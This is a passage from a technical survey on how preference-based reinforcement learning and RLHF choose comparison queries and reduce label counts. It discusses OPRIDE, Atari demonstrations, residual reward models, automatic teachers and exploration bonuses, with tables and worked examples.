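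$$\mathbb E\big|\Delta\cdot(\theta_0-\theta_1)\big|=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}.$$

It asks the teacher only if this exceeds a threshold. Their rule maximises its square root to choose which pair to ask about, but here the quantity determines whether to ask at all.

Consider again the 100 labelled pairs that differed by 1 in speed and by 0.1 in torso height, with $\sigma=1$ and a threshold of 0.2. A new pair that differs by 1 in speed scores 0.11, so the program doesn't request a label. It does request one for a pair that differs by 0.5 in height, which scores 0.56. After 28 labels on such pairs, their score drops below 0.2 and the program stops requesting them. Two nearly identical twitches would score close to zero from the start, so this rule wouldn't select them, as the entropy rule does.

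The algorithm also avoids near-identical pairs by comparing the latest policy with the one from the previous round. Two runs of the same policy become more alike as the policy settles on fixed actions, and comparing them would then reveal little. The same random draws help the agent explore, because planning with randomly perturbed weights leads it to try behaviour whose reward is still uncertain.

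The paper proves that the algorithm comes close to the best possible trade-off between the reward lost during learning and the number of queries. It also extends the approach to nonlinear rewards by sampling whole models of the reward and the environment. But the guarantee depends on the same constant $\kappa$ as Zhan and colleagues' bound, and $\kappa$ is already about 22,000 for episodes of ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The rule is therefore more useful in practice than the bound.

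### Choosing by value in a fixed dataset

Choosing queries by disagreement about rewards can select behaviour that no good policy would show, as with the rolling robot. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures disagreement about long-term value. The method uses a fixed dataset of trajectories, and the agent collects no more.

The program trains several reward models on the labels so far. For each one, it trains a value function $V$, which estimates the long-term reward that a good policy could obtain from a state. For trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, it chooses the pair with the largest

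$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

If one function gives a stagger 10 and a hop 6, and another gives them 6 and 9, the score is $|4-(-3)|=7$. If the two functions differ by the same amount on each trajectory, the score is zero, as it should be, since a comparison cannot reveal a shared offset. The rolls would probably score low too, because a robot can get up and walk after rolling in either direction, so the future reward may be similar even if the models disagree about the roll.

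When it trains the final policy after the queries, OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor where the value estimates vary most. Factors of 0.7 to 0.8 work well. At 0.99, rewards about 100 steps ahead still matter a good deal, but at 0.7 only the next few do, so an overestimated reward far ahead has less influence.

Yang and colleagues gave every method ten queries per task. On ten Meta-World tasks, their method, OPRIDE, scored 65 on average. The best rival, which also chooses queries for their information about the best policy, scored 57, and a method based on disagreement about rewards scored 30. On six maze tasks, OPRIDE's lead over the best rival was smaller, at 57 to 53.

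The three versions below all used the lower discount and differed only in how they chose their queries, so comparing them isolates the effect of query choice.

| Task | Random | Reward disagreement | Value disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Close a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Close a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
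| Insert a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach a target | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Reward disagreement beat random choice on three tasks and lost on four, so its success on Lee and colleagues' four-legged robot doesn't carry over to these tasks. Value disagreement was best on all seven, though only level with random choice on pressing the button. Most of its average lead over random choice comes from inserting the peg and sweeping.

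The theory behind OPRIDE explains less of this than it seems to. Its error bound still contains the complexity of the reward functions, even though Yang and colleagues argue that value functions are often much simpler and should therefore take fewer queries to determine. The bound's preference term shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so halving that term takes about four times as many queries.

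A person would also have to wait after each answer while the method updates the reward models and value functions. Sharing most of the network among the reward models reduces the computing time, and the wait matters less with ten queries than with 1,000.

Ten labels are enough only because the dataset already contains useful behaviour. About 5% of the data came from a scripted policy with added noise, which an untrained robot would have been very unlikely to match. Yang and colleagues also trained agents on the same data with every reward set to zero. These agents averaged 37 over seven tasks, compared with 60 for OPRIDE. On the object-pushing task, they scored 57.5 and OPRIDE scored 59.1, so the labels added little there.

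## What if the agent does not start from random behaviour?

A teacher can give useful answers from the first query if the agent already behaves sensibly. To achieve this, designers can train the agent on recordings of an expert doing the task, give it a rough hand-written reward to follow, or start from a network trained on other data, as developers of language models do. However, later queries will also depend on this initial behaviour.

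### Recordings of an expert

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) described two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. Random exploration produces clips that are too alike, and even good comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. The researchers therefore added demonstrations, which were recordings of an expert game tester playing.

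Demonstrations can be useful even if the agent they produce isn't skilled. In the task with 20 stages, an agent that acts at random gets through all of them about once in a million attempts. An agent that copies the expert's move correctly 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts, so the first queries can include the last stages.

The method works as follows.

1. The agent trains on the recordings alone. The loss pushes the predicted long-term value of the expert's action at least 1 above that of every other action. If the values are 3.0 for the expert's action and 2.5 for the best alternative, the loss is 0.5.
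2. The agent plays, and the program draws the first 500 queries from this play.
3. In some runs, the program also pairs each of the 1,000 clips in those queries with a random clip from the recordings and labels the recording as better. This adds 1,000 labels without taking up the teacher's time.
4. The program fits the reward model, and the agent trains on the recordings again, now with learned rewards.
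5. The usual loop begins. The recordings stay in the agent's memory, and it goes on imitating them while it maximises the learned reward.

The full budget was 6,800 labels over 50 million steps, and other runs used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. Most labels came from a scripted teacher. The table shows average scores with the full budget. The agents with demonstrations also had the automatic labels.

| Game | Expert | Labels only | Labels and demonstrations | True reward and demonstrations |
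|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |

Demonstrations helped most on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Q*bert and a ninth game, Hero, where extra labels without demonstrations brought no improvement. On Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement. Ibarz and colleagues had added Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero because they are difficult to explore, so the results support the view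 that poor exploration was the obstacle in those games. Demonstrations hurt performance on Enduro because the expert drove worse than the agents that learned without them.

Even with demonstrations, many queries were uninformative. In a large share of the pairs from Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, neither clip earned any points, so the scripted teacher declared a tie. Without the automatic labels, learning from comparisons made the agent much worse at Private Eye than pure imitation did. Those labels always involve a clip of skilled play, which probably provided the contrast missing from the agent's own clips.

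The result on Montezuma's Revenge also depends on the scripted teacher. When human contractors gave the feedback instead, they punished the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of human labels were wrong, which had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in this one. The contractors also seemed to prefer clips of the agent exploring in a particular direction, which trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

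### What do demonstrations cost?

The full budget takes about nine hours at the 750 labels per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed. The recordings took between 12 and 84 minutes per game, and with them people typically needed half the total time to reach the same performance. That total doesn't include the time the expert had spent becoming good at the games.

For many tasks, nobody can supply such recordings at a reasonable price. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the environment may be too complex or the demonstrator too inexperienced, and that poor demonstrations limit any policy learned from them. For example, a person could hardly produce the simulated backflip by setting every motor's torque at every time step. The objection is therefore most serious for tasks that people can judge but not perform, which are the tasks for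 which comparisons are most useful.

Limited skill is less of a worry when the agent also learns from comparisons. On Pong, Enduro and Breakout, the agents outscored the expert they had imitated. On several harder games they scored far below the expert, reaching only 9% of the expert's score on Montezuma's Revenge.

Imitation can also fail for trivial reasons. In one case, the program hid the score slightly differently in the recorded demonstrations than on the agents' screens, and the agents scored zero on the games that depended most on demonstrations.

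An agent may lose what it learned from demonstrations as training continues. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the usual method as first fitting a model to the demonstrations and then fine-tuning the reward model on preferences. This works well in practice, but the agent can forget information that only the demonstrations contain, or never use it if it explores too little. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the imitation loss during training, scores rose on Enduro, where the expert was poor, and fell on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

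*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a theoretical study of combining demonstrations with preference comparisons. An expert's trajectories first narrow the policies the agent has to consider, and comparisons between new trajectories then refine its estimate of what the expert prefers. The aim is to show how much the demonstrations reduce regret in the second phase. The analysis assumes that a known function already turns each trajectory into suitable features, so it addresses the random start but not how to find a compact description.

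Demonstrations can also supply the skilled movements that a dynamics model like ReQueST's can't learn from random behaviour. Where such recordings are too expensive or dangerous to make, *RENEW* (2026) proposes training the dynamics model on comparisons as well. People judge which of two segments looks more realistic, not which is closer to the goal. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-probability that the dynamics model gives to a segment, the predicted preference is

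$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\ell(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\ell(\sigma^1)}+e^{\ell(\sigma^2)}}.$$

Suppose the dynamics model gives a clip of an agent passing through a wall four times the probability of a clip in which the wall stops it. The predicted probability that a person prefers the impossible clip is then 80%. If the person chooses the realistic clip, training lowers the probability of the impossible one. But a teacher who judged only progress through the maze might prefer the impossible clip, because the agent reaches the exit sooner. Labels about realism therefore have to be separate from labels about the goal, which requires extra queries and offsets some of the effort saved on demonstrations.

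### Correcting a rough reward

Writing a rough reward is often easier than demonstrating a task. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues keep such a reward fixed and use labels only to learn a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big).$$

The prior reward $r^0$ exists before training, and $r'$ is a neural network fitted to the labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For an arm that has to push a block to a target, the prior might be the negative of the distance from the hand to the block. The arm soon learns to approach the block, so the teacher can compare ways of touching it instead of random waving.

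The prior replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. When the researchers set the prior to zero, their method initially did worse than PEBBLE, which suggests that guidance from the prior had been substituting for exploration.

The prior took one of three forms: a simple handwritten formula, such as a distance; a program GPT-5 wrote from a task description, the best of five attempts; or a reward learned from 50 demonstrations (100 for tasks with camera images). With a scripted teacher, all three improved on PEBBLE across eight simulated tasks with ten runs each. GPT-5's rewards worked best on the robot-arm tasks, but on walking tasks the agent learned more slowly with them than with the handwritten formula, which only penalised a torso that wasn't upright.

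Rewards learned from demonstrations did slightly worse than the other two on the arm tasks, because they gave little guidance in states the demonstrations didn't cover. On a button-pressing task, fine-tuning the demonstration-based reward on preferences stalled at 20% success, while keeping it fixed and learning a correction reached 100%.

Agents that started with a prior needed far fewer labels. When the researchers cut each batch from 50 labels to five (from 5,000 in total to 500), PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while agents with a handwritten or GPT-5 prior still succeeded at least 85% of the time. The labels were still necessary, since agents trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. In the trial with five volunteers and 400 queries, the agent with a prior also learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often.

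The policies also transferred to a physical arm. After 600,000 steps of simulated training, the arm picked up a block and carried it to a target in 85% of trials, while PEBBLE's policy never succeeded. On the easier pushing task, both methods eventually succeeded at least 90% of the time. The training labels came from the true rewards in simulation, so the trials test transfer to a real robot but not learning from people.

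A prior can be badly wrong without ruining the result. When the researchers reversed the sign of the handwritten formula, an agent trained on it alone learned nothing, but an agent that also had labels still reached 100%. However, the program scales the prior to a standard deviation of 1 and keeps the correction learned from labels between −1 and 1, so no number of labels can reverse the order of two states whose prior scores differ by more than 2.

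### When a program answers the queries

GPT-5 wrote its rewards before training began. A language model, or a model that reads images, could instead answer the queries in place of people, as PrefCLM proposes. This would save most of the human time, and the model could also provide the tens of thousands of labels that nearly identical clips require.

Whether this helps depends on the kind of mistakes the automatic teacher makes. Suppose a perfect judge would prefer one clip 90% of the time, and the teacher flips 10% of the answers at random. The teacher then prefers that clip 82% of the time, so it still favours the right clip, and more labels will make this clear. But if the teacher can't detect whether a button moved and always prefers the clip with the hand closer to the button, more labels only strengthen the wrong rule in the reward model.

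Random mistakes can also do a lot of damage when labels are scarce. Cao and colleagues measured final success rates on the button-pressing task with faulty scripted teachers.

| Prior reward | Answers drawn from Bradley-Terry | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Handwritten | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

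The first column of results used PEBBLE and the other two used MRN, so only comparisons within a column are fair. A good prior made the agent much more tolerant of mistakes in the feedback, up to a point. If an automatic teacher had an error rate of 15%, its mistakes would probably cancel much of the benefit of its cheap labels. The test covers only random errors.

The automatic labels in the Atari experiments show the effect of a systematic error. They always ranked a recording of the expert above the agent's own play. On Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, this ranking was nearly always correct at the beginning, and the labels helped. On Breakout, the expert never used the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel and bounce the ball behind the wall, and the extra labels made the agents worse. The labels also stayed in the training data after the agent had improved.

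A designer could have a program answer the early queries and people answer the later ones. The program might only need to tell a fall from a step, which is easier than ranking two gaits. But unless the designer discarded the program's answers after the handover, the human labels would have to outweigh any consistent mistakes in them.

### Why can language models learn from so few comparisons?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. A network with random weights would produce strings of unrelated fragments, much as a robot acting at random would twitch on the floor.

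Developers of language models don't start from random behaviour. The network first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and then usually learns to imitate examples of good answers, which are a form of demonstration. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) put the data for preference training at tens of millions of tokens, compared with trillions for the text prediction phase.

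Their experiment shows that a moderate number of comparisons can substantially improve a model that has already learned from example answers. They trained such a model, with eight billion weights, in three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another network, trained to predict preferences, chose the better one. With ordinary preference training, the score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat answers, rose from 9.1 to 23.3 after the first round and 27.3 after the third. The first 20,000 comparisons brought more than three quarters of the gain.

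Those labels came from an automatic teacher, and the count excludes the data used to train it. The teacher may also have introduced errors. Between the first and third rounds, the score on school mathematics problems fell from 77.8 to 72.9, while the chat scores kept rising. The drop could be chance, or the judge may have rewarded good style more than correct arithmetic.

A coherent starting point explains part of the efficiency. Two readable answers to the same question can differ in accuracy, tone or length, so a teacher has something to compare. The reward model also only needs to be accurate on answers like those the language model gives. But coherence isn't the whole explanation, because even if only three tokens made sense at each position, there would be about $5\times10^{47}$ sensible texts of 100 tokens.

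The other part is the representation. A reward model for text normally starts from a network that has already learned to predict text, so its internal description of an answer reflects much of the answer's meaning and style. The labels are then needed mostly to determine how that description relates to people's preferences. If the description has 4,096 numbers, the linear rule of $100d$ would still require about 410,000 labels, several times more than Xie and colleagues used. Either the answers vary along far fewer than 4,096 directions or a rougher estimate of the reward is good enough, and probably both.

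Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) support the idea of few directions in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They expect the features of real prompts and answers to lie on a low-dimensional surface because the diversity of prompts is limited. If the prompts cover more of that surface as they accumulate, the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ prompts. But the theorem assumes that the reward is linear and that the learner receives the true reward of every answer. It therefore explains how training on some prompts can carry over to others, but not how many comparisons a teacher must supply.

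A pretrained representation has to suit the task. Ibarz and colleagues used part of a network trained on small photographs in their Atari reward model, but this helped only slightly, on a few games. For walking robots, nobody has data comparable to the text used to train language models, at least not for an arbitrary new body.

### Answers the model almost never gives

Starting from good behaviour doesn't guarantee varied queries. If a model answers a question in nearly the same way every time, comparing two of its answers gives as little information as comparing two clips of a robot on the floor. The label also gives no information about a third kind of answer that appears in neither sample.

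Suppose the ideal response to some family of questions appears once in a million samples. Two answers to each of 20,000 prompts make 40,000 samples, so the chance that at least one is ideal is about 4%. Xie and colleagues use proofs as an example. People can often check a proof more easily than they can find one, so labels could in principle teach a model to write proofs beyond its present ability, but the model is unlikely to produce a new and correct proof by chance.

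The usual training objective reinforces this tendency. To stop the model from drifting into nonsense that the reward model happens to like, developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $y$ is an answer, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The formula on the right gives the best policy under the penalty.

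If the starting policy gives an answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that answer has reward 1 while all others have reward 0, then with $\beta=1$ the best policy gives it only 0.27% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 22,000, and the best policy gives it 96% of the time. A weak penalty therefore lets the best policy give rare, high-reward answers often, but training can reliably favour an answer only after it, or a similar enough answer, has appeared in a comparison.

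### Does training need an exploration bonus?

Xie and colleagues proved that ordinary sampling can fail when the penalty is weak (small $\beta$). They analysed online direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and treats $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ as the reward implied by the policy's probabilities. In each round, the current policy writes two answers and a teacher compares them. Even with only two possible answers, there is a starting policy that gives the good one so rarely that it may never appear in a comparison, so every policy up to round $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ may remain clearly worse than the best one.

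Their remedy, exploratory preference optimisation, changes one line of the algorithm. It minimises

$$L_{\text{labels}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i),$$

where $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the ordinary preference loss and each $\tilde y_i$ is an answer written by the starting policy. The added term lowers the probability of answers like these, and probability moves to answers that the starting policy seldom gives. If the teacher dislikes the new answers, the preference loss pushes them back down. Each query compares an answer from the current policy with one from the starting policy.

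Under their assumptions, the error shrinks as

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

over $T$ rounds, leaving out logarithms of $T$ and factors for the range of the rewards. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. $C$ measures how well a single, ideally chosen distribution of answers could cover everything those policies might write. In the example with two answers, $C$ is at most 2 however weak the penalty is. For real text, $C$ could be enormous, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

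Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their algorithm fits a model to the preferences, computes the policy that would be best if the model were correct, and samples one answer in each query from that policy, without an exploration bonus. The other answer again comes from the starting policy. They proved that total regret after $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$, whereas the guarantee for exploratory preference optimisation allows it to grow roughly as $\sqrt T$.

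The proof relies on the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for $\pi^*$ implies that the best policy changes any answer's probability by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ from the starting policy. An answer that the best policy gives often must therefore appear now and then in samples from the starting policy. With a strong penalty, the agent gains little under this objective by finding answers that its starting policy almost never produces.

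But the same factor multiplies the regret bound. The table compares the two results for rewards between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues' proof covers only penalties below about 0.087.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Rounds in which ordinary sampling can fail | Factor in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not covered | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | not covered | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 490 million |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ |

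The theorems are compatible. With a fixed, fairly strong penalty and many rounds, greedy sampling has the better guarantee and needs less computation. With a weak penalty, its guarantee is useless at realistic numbers of labels, and deliberate exploration has the better one. Both theorems assume that the candidates include the true solution, which is the true preference model for Wu and colleagues and the best policy under the penalty for Xie and colleagues. The theorem for exploratory preference optimisation also assumes an exact solution to an optimisation problem that probably gets harder as $\beta$ falls.

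Wu and colleagues' experiments hardly test the disputed case. Their simulations used six actions and $\beta=1$, so no action could become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start. A few dozen samples would normally include most of the actions. Greedy sampling did about as well as methods with a bonus, though its total regret was slightly higher.

In Xie and colleagues' language-model experiment, the final AlpacaEval score was 29.4 with the bonus and 27.3 without it. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. They caution that separate runs can differ by three or four points. After the first round, the version with the bonus scored slightly lower on both benchmarks. The final mathematics score was 76.0 with the bonus and 72.9 without it, which is encouraging but also comes from a single run of each version.

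Some bonuses don't encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examined methods that inflate the reward model by the highest penalised reward any policy could achieve. They proved that this bonus doesn't change the resulting policies under the KL penalty. With several other penalties, it pulls the policy back towards the starting policy, $\pi_0$. This happens because the policy in the bonus is also penalised for leaving $\pi_0$, so the reward rises most where $\pi_0$ already puts its probability.

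They propose that a bonus should encourage an answer more the less often the starting policy gives it. The term in exploratory preference optimisation meets this condition because it pushes down an answer's probability in proportion to $\pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$. Their replacement bonus generally improved on sampling without a bonus in tests with language models. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also goes beyond the KL penalty, but it adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to the fitted reward and compares answers from the latest policy and the previous one.

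If developers know what kind of answer is missing, they may not need an exploration bonus. They can write some examples and train the model to imitate them before collecting any comparisons. If this raises the probability of such an answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, 40,000 samples will contain about 40 of them instead of probably none, so ordinary sampling can supply them for comparison. A bonus is more useful when nobody can write the missing answer but people would recognise it.
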